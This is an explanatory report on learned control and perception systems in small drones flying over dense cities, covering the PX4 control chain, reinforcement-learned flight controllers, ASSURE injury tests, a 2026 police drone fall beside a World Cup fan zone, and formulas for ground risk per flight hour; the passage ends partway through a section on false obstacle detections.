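# Learned control systems in small drones over crowded cities: how they fail, whom they can injure, and what reduces the risk

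## What controls a small drone and where learning comes in

A small drone is an aircraft that carries no people and weighs from under a kilogram to a few tens of kilograms. US law sets the limit for "small" at 55 pounds (25 kg), which some delivery drones exceed. Retailers deliver parcels and meals by drone, police forces use drones to carry cameras, and event organisers fly hundreds at once in light shows. Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported more than 800,000 commercial deliveries on three continents by May 2026 (Wing, 2026). Many drone flights pass over bystanders, people on the ground who take no part in the flight and have not agreed to any risk.

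Software keeps a drone in the air, and engineers no longer write all of it by hand. They fit the behaviour of some parts, called learned components, to data or simulated practice instead of writing rules. Some learned components detect people in camera images. Others, so far mostly in research, control the motors directly. The harm an error in a learned component can do to a bystander depends on where the component sits in the chain of control and what comes after it.

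### From sensors to motors

A multirotor, an aircraft lifted by several propellers, steers only by running some motors faster than others, and it would soon tip over if the motor speeds stopped changing. Delivery companies keep their control software private, but anyone can read the code of PX4, an open-source autopilot that many research groups and drone makers use. The table below follows PX4's documentation and slides by two of its maintainers, Grob and Bresciani (2020), *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors*. The figure for the attitude loop comes from one user's measurement on one circuit board, reported in the forum thread *Changing the Frequency of the Position Controller to 100Hz*. The rates for obstacle detection and planning are typical orders of magnitude and differ between aircraft.

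| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | Rotation and acceleration of the airframe | Digital readings | 1,000, merged into 250 |
| State estimate | Motion readings, satellite position, air pressure, compass | Position, height, speed, attitude | 100 |
| Obstacle detection | Camera images, distance readings | Obstacle map, labelled objects | Tens |
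| Route planning | Address, map, forbidden areas | List of waypoints | Once, then on changes |
| Path planning | Waypoints, obstacles, state estimate | A moving target point | A few to tens |
| Position and velocity loops | Target point, state estimate | Total thrust and tilt | 100 |
| Attitude loop | Wanted and estimated tilt | Rotation speeds | 200 |
| Rate loop and mixer | Wanted and measured rotation speeds | One command per motor | 800 |

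Grob and Bresciani describe the motion sensors sending data to the estimator on a slow, unfiltered path and to the innermost control loop on a fast path, filtered to reduce vibration noise.

The state estimate is the drone's running calculation of its own position, height, speed and attitude (how it tilts and which way it faces). PX4 computes it with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates two steps. It predicts the new state from the motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with whatever other measurement has arrived, such as a satellite position:

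x = x_pred + K · (z − h(x_pred))

Here z is the measurement, h(x_pred) is the measurement that the prediction implies, and K is a weight that grows as the measurement becomes more precise relative to the prediction. Without the correction, an accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high for one minute puts the position estimate off by ½ × 0.01 × 60², or 18 metres. The later stages take the estimate as given, so an error in it can send the drone to the wrong place even when those stages work correctly.

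Obstacle detection uses images and distance readings to locate obstacles for the path planner. The route is usually set before take-off. In flight, the path planner adjusts it to avoid detected obstacles and sends the flight controller a target point that moves along the path.

The flight controller is the software that turns this desired motion into motor commands. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show four loops, each setting the target for the next. Suppose a gust has pushed the drone one metre off its path. The position loop multiplies that error by a fixed number, the gain, to get a target velocity, which it caps at a set maximum. The velocity loop compares this target with the estimated velocity and computes a target acceleration from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change (a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative). A multirotor accelerates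 sideways by tilting, so the controller converts the acceleration into a tilt angle. An acceleration of 4 m/s², an example from Grob and Bresciani, needs a tilt of about 22 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 4/9.81. The attitude loop converts the tilt error into a target rotation speed, and the rate loop converts the error in rotation speed into torque.

The mixer is the last stage. If u lists the motor outputs and m the resulting thrust and torques, the airframe's geometry gives a matrix B with m = B·u. The mixer works backwards from m to u, using u = B⁺·m, where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, and keeps each motor within its limits. If a demand exceeds those limits, the motors can meet only part of it, so a controller with no fault can still fail in a strong gust. Many delivery aircraft also have wings for cruise. On these, PX4 runs a multirotor and a fixed-wing controller, separately for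 most of the flight and together during the transition between hover and cruise.

### Learned perception in commercial service

Delivery drones already use neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, to help detect obstacles. Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* describes sensors that measure the distance to the ground and nearby objects, and software that uses these measurements to build a three-dimensional map of points. Learned vision models on the onboard computer also label what is below the drone as road, tree and so on, a task called semantic segmentation. If a car occupies the delivery spot, the drone moves over slightly.

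Amazon likewise says its MK30 drone uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft, and can avoid trampolines and clotheslines missing from satellite imagery. According to an older Amazon text, *A drone program taking flight*, the company uses stereo vision for static objects such as a chimney and machine learning for moving ones such as a paraglider. Stereo vision computes distance from the shift of an object between images taken from different positions. Before the drone descends, the software must establish that a small area around the delivery point is clear. The version of the text in Robotics 24/7, *Amazon's Drone Delivery Program is "Taking Off"*, says that "explainable" stereo vision runs in parallel with AI for this check.

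That pairing is sensible because geometry can reveal an object that was not in the training images, while a trained network can recognise a person lying on a lawn, who barely rises above the ground. How much it helps depends on how often both miss the same thing. Amazon's description gives no figure for that and does not explain which one prevails when they disagree. These accounts also do not establish whether any part of Wing's or Amazon's route planning or flight control is learned. A crash of one of their aircraft is therefore not evidence against learned control unless an investigation identifies a learned component as a cause.

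Small drones will probably carry more powerful computers. AVweb's *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones* reports that Wing is evaluating a computer capable of 78 trillion operations per second, which would allow larger networks. The companies gave no date for operational use.

### Flight controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program tries actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is the reward, and the program that maps situations to actions is the policy. Formally, training looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise the expected sum

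J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r is the reward for action a in state s at time step t, and γ, slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Early attempts at flight end in crashes, so engineers run the trials in a simulator.

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) show the whole procedure on a 1.2 kg four-rotor drone in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*. They weighed the drone, estimated its resistance to rotation from a design drawing and worked out the motors' thrust from their speed in hover. They entered these values into a simulator, where they rewarded the policy for staying near a target point and penalized it for tilting, speed and abrupt changes in the commands. The resulting network takes in 15 numbers, which PX4's *Neural Networks* lists for the published module: three for the distance to the goal, six for orientation, three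 for speed and three for rotation. It outputs four numbers, one per motor, so it replaces every loop in the lower part of the table, including the mixer.

The learned controller ran 650 times a second on an ordinary flight-control board, and each run took 138 millionths of a second, about 9 per cent of the time available. The drone flew a square in a laboratory where external cameras measured its position, and the team used the conventional controller for takeoff and landing. Tracking was similar to that in simulation, but the motor commands matched less well, which Hegre and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate estimate of how quickly the motors respond.

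Such mismatches between simulator and aircraft are the persistent problem with this method. The usual remedy is to vary the simulated drone's mass, motors and other properties during training, which widens the training conditions, the range of situations from which the policy learned. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, explain that a policy without memory cannot distinguish a weak drone from a strong one, so it must fly every drone as cautiously as the weakest requires. They simulated 1,000 different quadrotors (drones with four rotors), trained a separate teacher policy for each, and then trained one small network with memory to imitate all the teachers. The network has 2,084 adjustable numbers and adapts within milliseconds, using the drone's response to its first commands. It flew ten real quadrotors, one of them with a flexible frame. They weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kg,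 and even the heaviest was light for a parcel-delivery drone.

This network has also flown outdoors, where it followed a figure of eight at up to 12 m/s in wind of about 5 m/s and flew straight lines at more than 17 m/s, according to *RAPTOR*, PX4's guide to the version now included in the autopilot. The developers report no crashes, but they advise doing the first test with a spring-loaded switch that hands control back as soon as the pilot lets go.

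Other groups replace less of the conventional controller with a learned policy. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy outputs only a total thrust and rotation speeds, and a conventional PID loop on a palm-sized drone carries them out. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its policy 50 times a second above a conventional controller that runs 200 times a second, on a modified copy of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. Eschmann and colleagues note that most neural flight control still works this way. This keeps the fastest loop, where there is the least time to correct an error, in code that engineers know well.

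The conventional control chain is still the most widely used, according to the same source. When PX4 added its first neural control mode in version 1.17, the announcement described it as "not a replacement for the production controller". The RAPTOR module, added in version 1.18, which PX4 lists as the current stable release, is also labelled "experimental". *Experimental Onboard Neural Net*, a forum post in the ArduPilot community, describes a network being built for tasks such as detecting turbulence and expressly excludes guidance and control.

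### Learned planners and language models

A learned planner maps recent images and the direction of the goal to a short path or a velocity command, without first building a map and searching it. This shortens the delay between image and manoeuvre, so a drone can fly faster among trees or walls. Hegre and colleagues mention an example from their own laboratory, in which networks on a second, more powerful onboard computer produced high-level commands for collision-free flight. Drone racing has taken the idea furthest, but its policies are less general, which matters in a city, where the surroundings change every day. Eschmann and colleagues describe it as standard in racing to train a policy for one particular racetrack, so any change of surroundings requires full retraining.

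Language models, which are networks trained on text, and vision-language models, which are trained on text and images, belong at the top of the control chain. They can turn an instruction such as "look for damage on the north side of the roof" into waypoints or into calls to functions that the autopilot already has. Research groups have flown drones this way. These models can take a second or more to answer, which is far too slow for the inner loops, and the larger ones run on a server that the drone reaches by radio. When they make an error, the drone typically flies well but goes to the wrong roof. They are more useful in police and inspection work, where the task changes with each flight, than in parcel delivery, where the order already contains an address.

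### What engineers gain and what they lose

PX4's guide to RAPTOR justifies learned control on the grounds that the conventional chain loses information between its modules and needs experts to tune it. The position loop, for instance, has no input showing that a motor is already at its limit. Eschmann and colleagues point out that a new propeller or battery type often means tuning the loops again. Their network coped with four different propellers and with blows from a tool in flight. A policy that infers the drone's properties from its recent motion might also compensate for a chipped blade or a shifted load, though flying with a different propeller is a milder test than flying with a broken one.

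In exchange, engineers lose the ability to read the controller's behaviour from its code. In PX4's position loop, one line sets the gain and another the maximum speed, so anyone can work out in advance what velocity the loop will command for a given error. The network of Hegre and colleagues has roughly 3,200 adjustable numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own, so engineers have to run it to find out what it commands in a given situation. Trying just ten values for each of its 15 inputs would make 10¹⁵ cases, which would take the drone's own processor about 3,000 years at the measured 93 millionths of a second per case. Mathematical methods can bound the output of networks this small without trying every case, but vision networks, with many thousands of pixels as inputs, are much harder to analyse this way. After a crash, investigators can see in a conventional drone's log the velocity,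 tilt and rotation that each loop commanded, but a network that goes directly from state to motors produces no such intermediate record.

Even when a drone's control code is readable, its four interacting loops, with their filters and limits, can behave in ways its programmers did not expect. The programmers can, however, trace the behaviour to a line of code and change it.

### What a dense city adds

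Much of the record on drone delivery comes from residential areas with gardens. Wing's showcase is Logan, Australia, where it reached more than 1,000 of what it calls residential deliveries a day in 2022. Regulation may soon bring drones closer to towers and pavements. A proposed US rule, under review since July 2026, would permit flights over people and within 50 feet (15 metres) of a structure, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Flying in those conditions makes every stage of the control chain harder.

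Satellite positioning needs signals from at least four satellites. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others. A reflected signal travels further, which can shift the computed position by tens of metres. If the filter gives such a measurement a high weight K, the state estimate shifts too. Steel in buildings also disturbs the compass.

Wind is uneven between towers. Streets channel it, corners speed it up, and a drone that leaves the shelter of a façade can be hit by the full wind within a second. The flight controller must then tilt the drone further and draw more thrust from motors that are already lifting a parcel.

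Cables and cranes are hard for cameras. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers almost 5 centimetres at 30 metres, so a cable one centimetre thick fills about a fifth of a pixel. A crane is large enough to detect, but it may have gone up since the last map was made, and its arm swings.

Walls and other transmitters weaken radio links. A festival or a football match adds tens of thousands of phones to the band many drones use, so the connection to a remote supervisor can weaken where intervention would matter most.

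A drone in trouble over a city centre has few places to land, because the flat surfaces within range are mostly roads with traffic, pavements and roofs of unknown strength. Over a suburb, it can often reach a lawn.

Finally, crowds form and disperse within minutes. Census maps count residents, so they show a stadium district as nearly empty even when fifty thousand people are leaving the stadium. A route planned at noon over an empty square can cross a demonstration by two o'clock. Unless someone tells the route planner, only the drone's perception stage can detect the change.

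## How a falling drone harms people and how the risk is calculated

Loss of control means that a drone no longer follows its intended path and nobody can bring it back. Over a city centre, the drone will then probably come down on a street, a roof or a person. A one-kilogram drone hits about as hard whether the failure came from a learned component, a worn connector or a gust, because it falls at much the same speed. Researchers can therefore study the injuries, and calculate much of the risk, without knowing the cause.

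### Kinds of injury

A drone that falls on a standing adult tends to hit the head or shoulders, so the main dangers are a fractured skull, bleeding in the brain and a compressed neck. In 2017 ASSURE, a consortium of universities that does drone research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published its first collision study. Mississippi State University's announcement listed three main kinds of injury, with blunt force trauma first. CBS News reported that a falling light-show drone severely injured a boy in Florida.

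A falling drone's rotors can cut people, since some motors may still be running when it reaches the ground after a partial failure. The tip of a 24-centimetre propeller that turns 100 times a second moves at about 75 m/s. Such cuts rarely kill, but Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues (2021) note in *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019*, ASSURE's second collision study, that they have already left people with permanent disabilities. The FAA's *OOP Executive Summary* (2021) lists having no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin among the conditions for small drones that fly over people.

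A drone's lithium-ion battery can catch fire in a crash. If the impact tears the thin separator between a cell's two electrodes, the cell short-circuits and heats up, and the heat can set off neighbouring cells, a process called thermal runaway. People in a packed crowd may not be able to step back from the fire as they could on an open pavement.

Parts and payload can also fall separately from the drone. Batteries and cameras are denser than the drone and meet less air resistance, so they fall faster, and they hardly bend on impact. Arterburn and colleagues found that a loose part can injure more severely than a whole drone with the same energy, and they recommended standards for the latches that hold these parts. A boxed parcel behaves similarly, and one that weighs 2 kg and lands at 20 m/s has 400 joules of kinetic energy.

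A drone can also cause harm without touching anyone. It can startle a driver, who at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second, enough to reach a crossing or another lane. People who run from a burning drone can knock others down. Collision tests cannot measure such accidents, and the usual risk formula leaves them out.

### Impact energy and the US injury limits

A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. Its speed after a fall from height h is

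v = √[ (2mg / ρCA) · (1 − e^(−ρCAh/m)) ]

where m is the drone's mass, g is 9.81 m/s², ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³) and A is the area that the drone presents to the air. C is the drag coefficient, which is 0.8 in EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts*, a draft on which the European Union's aviation safety agency invited comments until November 2023. A 1 kg drone that presents 0.09 m² levels off at about 15 m/s. It has reached 11 m/s after 10 metres and 14 m/s after 30 metres, so flying higher than a ten-storey building adds almost nothing to the blow. Its kinetic energy at 15 m/s is ½ × 1 × 15², or about 110 joules.

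The US limits look far stricter than that. Under the rule the FAA summarised in 2021, a drone in one category for flight over people must not injure someone as severely as a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy would. In a category with tighter restrictions on where the drone may fly, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules). A 1.2 kg wooden block gains 15 joules in a fall of 1.2 metres and 34 joules in a fall of 2.8 metres. The energy of the 1 kg drone is seven times the lower limit and three times the higher one.

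The drone could still pass, because the rule compares injuries. A drone may carry more energy than the limit if it hurts a person no worse than the rigid object would. Most drones are far from rigid. Their arms bend, the shell cracks and the battery shifts, which absorbs energy and makes the impact last longer. A longer impact lowers the average force, which is the change in momentum divided by the time it takes. Stopping 1 kg from 15 m/s takes 7,500 newtons over 2 milliseconds but 1,500 newtons over 10. Most drones also hit off-centre, so they spin, glance off and carry the rest of their energy to the ground.

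### The ASSURE collision tests

Arterburn and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. In an 18-month project for the FAA, teams at several universities tested 16 drones and other objects weighing between 0.3 and 6 kg. They first switched off one, two or all of a drone's motors in hover and at full speed and recorded how it fell, which gave them realistic speeds and orientations for the impacts. They then dropped or launched the drones at a simplified head and neck and at a full crash-test dummy, and simulated impacts on computer models of the human body. The report's tables list 112 completed dummy impacts. Its summary gives 133, which appears to include cancelled tests.

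The most informative tests used cadavers because, unlike dummies, they can show fractures. The Ohio State University team struck the heads of four bodies 33 times with drones, at energies from 77 to 283 joules. Every impact had more than twice the energy allowed by the higher US limit, yet only one broke a bone. In that test, a DJI Phantom 3, a common camera drone of about 1.2 kg, hit the forehead at 22 m/s and an angle of 58 degrees, with about 270 joules. It caused a 13-centimetre fracture, graded moderate, or 2 on an injury scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

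Injury depended on the drone's material as well as its impact energy. The eBee+, a flexible fixed-wing drone of nearly the same weight as the Phantom, hit at the same 22 m/s with about 255 joules, 17 times the lower US limit, and broke nothing. Arterburn and colleagues concluded that it had a very low risk of fracturing a skull anywhere in its range of flight. Injury depended even more on where and at what angle the drone hit. In one Phantom test, a 9-degree change in the drone's pitch and a 2-inch (5 cm) shift of the impact point cut the head's acceleration by 73 per cent. The fracture result therefore applies to a nearly central hit, and Arterburn and colleagues call for research on how often such hits happen outside a laboratory.

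The low fracture count is limited evidence of safety. Even if the 33 impacts had been independent trials, the true fracture rate could be as high as about 16 per cent, and they were repeated blows to only four heads. An autopsy shows fractures but not concussion, which doctors diagnose by testing speech and movement. Criteria from American football and car crashes predicted a concussion in most of the impacts. The crash-test dummy had the build of an average-sized man, so its results don't cover children. The heaviest drone in the cadaver tests weighed about 4.4 kg and hit at only 9 m/s, the speed of a descent under a parachute. A 25 kg delivery drone at 20 m/s would carry 5,000 joules, and these results do not show that bending arms would make such a blow harmless.

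A regulator cannot ask every manufacturer for cadaver tests, so it needs measurements on dummies. One is peak head acceleration. Another is the head injury criterion from car-crash testing:

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · [ average of a between t₁ and t₂ ]^2.5

Here a is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity, and the window between t₁ and t₂ may last at most 15 milliseconds. The exponent makes a short, hard blow count for more than a long, soft one with the same change in speed. Arterburn and colleagues hit the dummy with a wooden block to translate the US limits into these measures. At 11 foot-pounds, the head's peak acceleration was 198 g and the HIC was about 590, below the car-crash limit of 700. At 25 foot-pounds, the peak was 384 g and the HIC was about 1,330.

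These measures predicted more fractures than occurred. According to the HIC, five of the cadaver impacts had a better than 85 per cent chance of breaking the skull, and 17 impacts exceeded 198 g. In four matched tests, however, the dummy's head accelerated on average 40 per cent less than the cadavers' heads, so a limit derived from cadavers would be too lenient for dummy readings. Arterburn and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from one kind of test body to another.

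The study still strongly challenged the fatality curves that the FAA had used for years, which came from the Range Commanders Council, a body of US military test ranges. Arterburn and colleagues judged the curves "overly conservative and largely not applicable" to drones that flex. ASSURE released the results in August 2019, as Unmanned Airspace reported. The FAA kept both of its proposed limits in the final rule but defined them in terms of impact by a rigid object. One method in a test standard from ASTM, an international standards body, compares a drone only with the energy at which peak acceleration would indicate a skull fracture, and a stricter one also covers the neck. The tester strikes the dummy with the drone in its most probable worst-case orientation. In December 2024 the FAA (2024) accepted a procedure written by Virginia Tech's drone test centre as one way to show that a drone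 meets the limits.

### A police drone beside a World Cup fan zone

Shortly after 9.40 p.m. on Tuesday 23 June 2026, a New York police drone crashed at 1 Water Street in Brooklyn, just south of the main entrance to the World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn Bridge Park, and its battery caught fire. The Brooklyn Eagle obtained statements from the police, the fire department and the manufacturer, Skydio. Officers had been flying the drone above the park when, according to the police, it "had a malfunction and fell from an elevated position". Firefighters and a hazardous-materials unit responded, the fire did not spread, and the fire department reported no injuries. The match on the screens had finished more than an hour earlier, but the fan zone stayed open until its normal closing time of ten.

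The drone was a Skydio X10, according to *Drone as first responder?* (2026), published by the trade site sUAS News. The cause was undetermined when the Brooklyn Eagle published its article. Skydio said the flight logs it had analysed contained no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the incident. That is hard to reconcile with the police account unless the failure left no trace in those logs. The police, the fire department and the company said nothing that pointed to a learned component.

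Another X10 belonging to the same police force had caught fire on a precinct roof in Brooklyn in May 2025. Skydio traced that fire to a worn battery connector. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company could now recognise early signs of such wear in the data its drones send back. He called it the first known case among customers after hundreds of thousands of flights (DroneXL, 2025). There is no evidence that the 2026 fall had the same cause.

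The fall in June involved an impact, a fire and a nearby crowd, but it hurt nobody. To judge how much of that was luck, we need to know how many people a falling drone would hit on average.

### Expected deaths per flight hour

Risk analysts multiply four numbers:

expected deaths per flight hour = rate of loss of control × people outdoors per square metre × critical area × chance that a struck person dies

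In symbols this is R = λ · σ · A · P. The critical area A is the area of ground within which a falling drone would strike a person, so σ · A is the expected number of people hit in one fall. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning*, use the same product to choose routes that trade safety against efficiency. For people in vehicles, they add a second product that replaces pedestrian density with traffic density. This term covers a drone that hits a car, but not a driver who swerves to avoid the drone.

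A regulator compares the result with a target level of safety, the highest rate of deaths per flight hour that it accepts. A common target for people on the ground is one death per million flight hours, which the European risk method also uses.

The rate of loss of control, λ, comes from flight records or from the failure rates of the parts, but public records are sparse. A police drone that fell in Taylor, Michigan, in July 2025 injured nobody, and its maker said the battery and drone had stopped communicating properly, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Taylor police drone crashes, department says online video is fake*. The local outlet that broke the story said the crash became public only after it requested the records. Crash counts based on news reports will therefore be too low.

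A single fall is too little evidence for a precise estimate of how often drones fall. New York police flew 2,595 drone operations in the first three months of 2026, the Brooklyn Eagle reports. If we assume each lasted half an hour, a year at that pace would total about 5,000 flight hours. One fall in that time would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900 hours to one per 200,000 hours.

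A learned component makes λ harder to estimate, because its error rate can change outside its training conditions. Flying may also be hardest where crowds are densest, in which case multiplying the average loss rate by the average density underestimates the risk. Suppose a drone spends 95 per cent of its time over quiet streets, with 0.001 people per square metre and one loss of control in 10,000 hours. It spends the other 5 per cent over a busy square, with 0.1 people per square metre and, because of radio interference and gusts, a loss rate five times as high. The true risk is then more than three and a half times the figure the averages give. An analyst therefore has to calculate the risk for each stretch of the route and add up the results.

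To estimate σ, the number of people outdoors per square metre, most analysts start from a census. A district with 25,000 residents per square kilometre has 0.025 per square metre, so if one in ten is outside, σ is 0.0025. Phone data can show changes during the day that a census misses.

### How large an area a drone endangers

The critical area depends on how steeply the drone comes down. If it falls straight, it can hit only people within reach of its own width. If it comes in at an angle θ, it also hits anyone standing in the strip that it crosses below head height, which has length h/tan θ for a person of height h. EASA's draft uses 35 degrees for drones up to a metre across, so the strip for a person 1.8 metres tall is 2.6 metres long. The formula for these drones is

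A = 2r · h/tan θ + ½πr²

where r is the person's radius plus half the drone's width. With 0.3 metres for the person and a drone one metre wide, r is 0.8 metres and A is about 5 m². For a multirotor that cannot glide and comes down at more than 60 degrees, the draft uses a circle, A = F · πr². The factor F allows for bouncing, thrown blades and scattered fragments. It is 2 for impacts up to 200 joules and rises to 7 for the heaviest aircraft, which gives about 4 m² for the same drone.

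Instead of calculating the area, an operator can take it from a table: 8 m² for drones up to one metre across, 80 m² up to three metres and 800 m² up to eight. A drone 1.1 metres wide therefore gets ten times the area of one a metre wide, and EASA concedes that its values may be too conservative just above a threshold. It gives the example of a 3.4-metre aircraft, which has a calculated area of 74 m² but would get 800 m² from the table. Wings increase the area because a winged drone glides in at a shallow angle. A winged drone with a 1.5-metre span sweeps about 25 m² before it starts to slide along the ground, if it descends at the 10 degrees that the draft assumes for larger drones.

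EASA defines the critical area as the area in which a person would be expected to die. An analyst who takes 8 m² from its table and then multiplies by P, the chance of dying, accounts for survival twice and understates the risk. With EASA's area, P should be 1. A smaller P is appropriate when the area includes everyone the drone would touch.

### The chance of dying and the effect of shelter

Chen and colleagues take the chance of dying from a formula that combines impact energy with shelter:

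P = 1 / ( 1 + √(α/β) · (β/E)^(1/4S) )

E is the impact energy and S describes the shelter, with larger values for more cover. When S is close to zero, the chance of death jumps from near zero to near one as E passes β, so β acts as the lethal energy for a person in the open. When S is 0.5, the chance of death is one half at E = α. With illustrative values of 100 joules for β and a million joules for α, a drone that hits with 500 joules has a 36 per cent chance of killing a lightly sheltered person (S = 0.1) and a 2 per cent chance of killing a better sheltered one (S = 0.5). For the 1 kg drone that hits with 110 joules, the chance of killing a lightly sheltered person is about 1 per cent.

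These results depend heavily on the constants, and the ASSURE tests are a reason for caution about any curve that uses energy alone. Such a curve would give the Phantom and the eBee+ nearly the same P, although Arterburn and colleagues rated the Phantom as more likely to fracture a skull.

Roofs, car bodies, awnings and trees shelter people in a city. A 1 kg drone is unlikely to break through a roof, so people indoors add almost nothing to the total risk. An analyst can account for this by counting only people outdoors in σ or by lowering P for everyone, but doing both for the same roof counts the protection twice. Shelter is missing where the risk is greatest, such as among the audience at a street festival or an open-air screening.

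### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and describe no particular aircraft. A drone loses control once in 10,000 flight hours over a fairly busy part of a city, where 0.01 people per square metre are outdoors. Its critical area is 10 m², and 30 per cent of those it strikes die:

1/10,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.3 = 3 deaths per million flight hours

The estimated risk is three times the target of one in a million. The operator could meet the target by cutting any one of the four terms to a third, for instance by using a drone that loses control once in 30,000 hours. Given the cadaver tests, the 30 per cent figure is probably too high for a flexible 1 kg drone, and it may be too low for a 20 kg drone. The other inputs are at least as uncertain. If three of them are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27.

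If the same drone flies over a crowd of 2 people per square metre, the density is 200 times as high and the formula gives 600 deaths per million hours. This is an overestimate because it counts all 20 people within the drone's 10 m² as hit. A small drone loses most of its energy when it hits the first one or two people, and then stops. If it hits two, the figure is 1/10,000 × 2 × 0.3, or 60 deaths per million hours, which is still 60 times the target.

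The table repeats the calculation for four densities. Its second column gives the chance that at least one person is inside the critical area, which is 1 − e^(−σA) if people are positioned at random.

| People outdoors per m² | Chance that a fall strikes someone | Deaths per million hours by the formula | The same, with at most two people struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3 | 3 |
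| 0.1 | 63% | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 600 | 60 |

The formula works well for scattered pedestrians but breaks down in a crowd, where the number of deaths levels off and the chance of hitting someone approaches 100%. Reducing the critical area from 10 m² to 2 m² barely lowers that chance, since a drone falling into the same crowd would still hit someone 98 times in 100.

The chance that a flight fails and the chance that a failure injures someone are therefore separate quantities, and an operator may have injured few people because either one is low. Suppose an operator makes 800,000 deliveries of ten minutes each, or about 133,000 flight hours. At the loss rate from the example, about 13 drones would fall. Over suburbs with 0.001 people outdoors per square metre, there is roughly a seven in eight chance that none of the 13 would hit anyone. Over crowds, practically every fall would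 hit someone, even with the same aircraft and software.

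## Errors in what the drone perceives

A drone can hit a wall even when its motors, battery and control loops all work as designed. The flight controller steers towards a target point but cannot check whether that point is clear of obstacles. It depends on the detection and planning stages for that, and on the state estimate for the drone's position.

Suppose a drone climbs out of a garden that has a cable strung ten metres above it. The cable is so faint in the camera images that the detector misses it, and the obstacle map marks the space around it as free. The path planner plots a straight climb through that space and moves the target point upwards. The drone follows the target to within a few centimetres until a propeller hits the cable. Control fails only then, because the broken blade cannot supply the thrust that the mixer commands. The control log shows accurate tracking until the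 collision, so investigators need the images and the obstacle map to find the error.

### Missed obstacles

A detector has to find an obstacle early enough for the drone to stop or swerve. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone cruises at about 67 miles per hour (30 m/s), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. If a drone at that speed needs half a second to detect an obstacle and plan, and then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels 15 + 30²/(2 × 5), or 105 metres, before it stops. If it instead swerves 5 metres to the side, accelerating at 4 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 1.6 seconds and the drone travels about 62 metres, including the delay.

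At those distances thin objects almost vanish from the image. The table below assumes a stereo pair of cameras 20 centimetres apart, each with a 90-degree view and 1,280 pixels across. The distance to an object is Z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length in pixels (640 here), B is the gap between the cameras and d is the object's shift between the two images. If the software misjudges the shift by δ pixels, the distance is wrong by roughly Z²·δ/(f·B), so the error grows with the square of the distance.

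| Distance | Width of a 1 cm cable | Width of a 1 m crane boom | Distance error from a half-pixel mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.6 pixels | 64 pixels | 0.4 m |
| 30 m | 0.2 pixels | 21 pixels | 3.5 m |
| 60 m | 0.1 pixels | 11 pixels | 14 m |
| 100 m | 0.06 pixels | 6 pixels | 39 m |

Stereo software also needs a feature it can find in both images. A plain wall has none. A cable that runs parallel to the line between the cameras looks the same at every point, so the software cannot determine which point in one image matches which in the other. A glass façade reflects the sky, and the software may compute the distance to a reflected cloud instead of to the glass.

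A learned detector could in principle do better by using context, as a person who sees two poles looks for the cable between them. But training images contain far more cars and pedestrians than cables or crane booms, and training aims to lower the network's average error, which rare objects barely affect. Labelling adds to the difficulty because annotators often draw a rectangle around each object, and the rectangle around a diagonal cable is almost entirely sky.

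Many networks also process a shrunken image to save computing time. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a network whose input is 224 pixels across, and reports that the network's main limitation is poor detection of small, distant objects, especially pedestrians. If the camera had a 90-degree view, a pedestrian at 30 metres would be less than two pixels wide and about seven tall. A one-metre crane boom at 100 metres would fill about one pixel.

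Weather and light also reduce what the camera can see. Low sun saturates part of the sensor and hides anything in that part of the image. A raindrop on the lens blurs the area behind it. At night the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the image when the drone turns. At 20 degrees per second, an exposure of a hundredth of a second smears the image over more than two pixels, several times the width of a cable seen from 30 metres.

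Taking more images of an obstacle helps less when the detector's errors share a cause. A detector that misses an obstacle in 20 per cent of images, at random, would miss it in ten consecutive images only about once in ten million encounters. But if it misses a cable because the cable is too thin, too rare in the training data or lost in glare, it will probably miss it in all ten. Detection benchmarks usually report an error rate per image, which is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a collision. The useful measure is the share of encounters in which the detector finds the obstacle too late or not at all. Running stereo vision alongside a learned detector has limited benefit for the same reason, because both work from the same images and both have difficulty detecting cables.

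### Obstacles and ground that are not there

A learned detector gives each possible object a score, and engineers choose the score above which the planner must react. Lowering this threshold detects more cables but also causes more false alarms. A detector that runs ten times a second processes 36,000 images an hour, so one false alarm per thousand images means 36 an hour.

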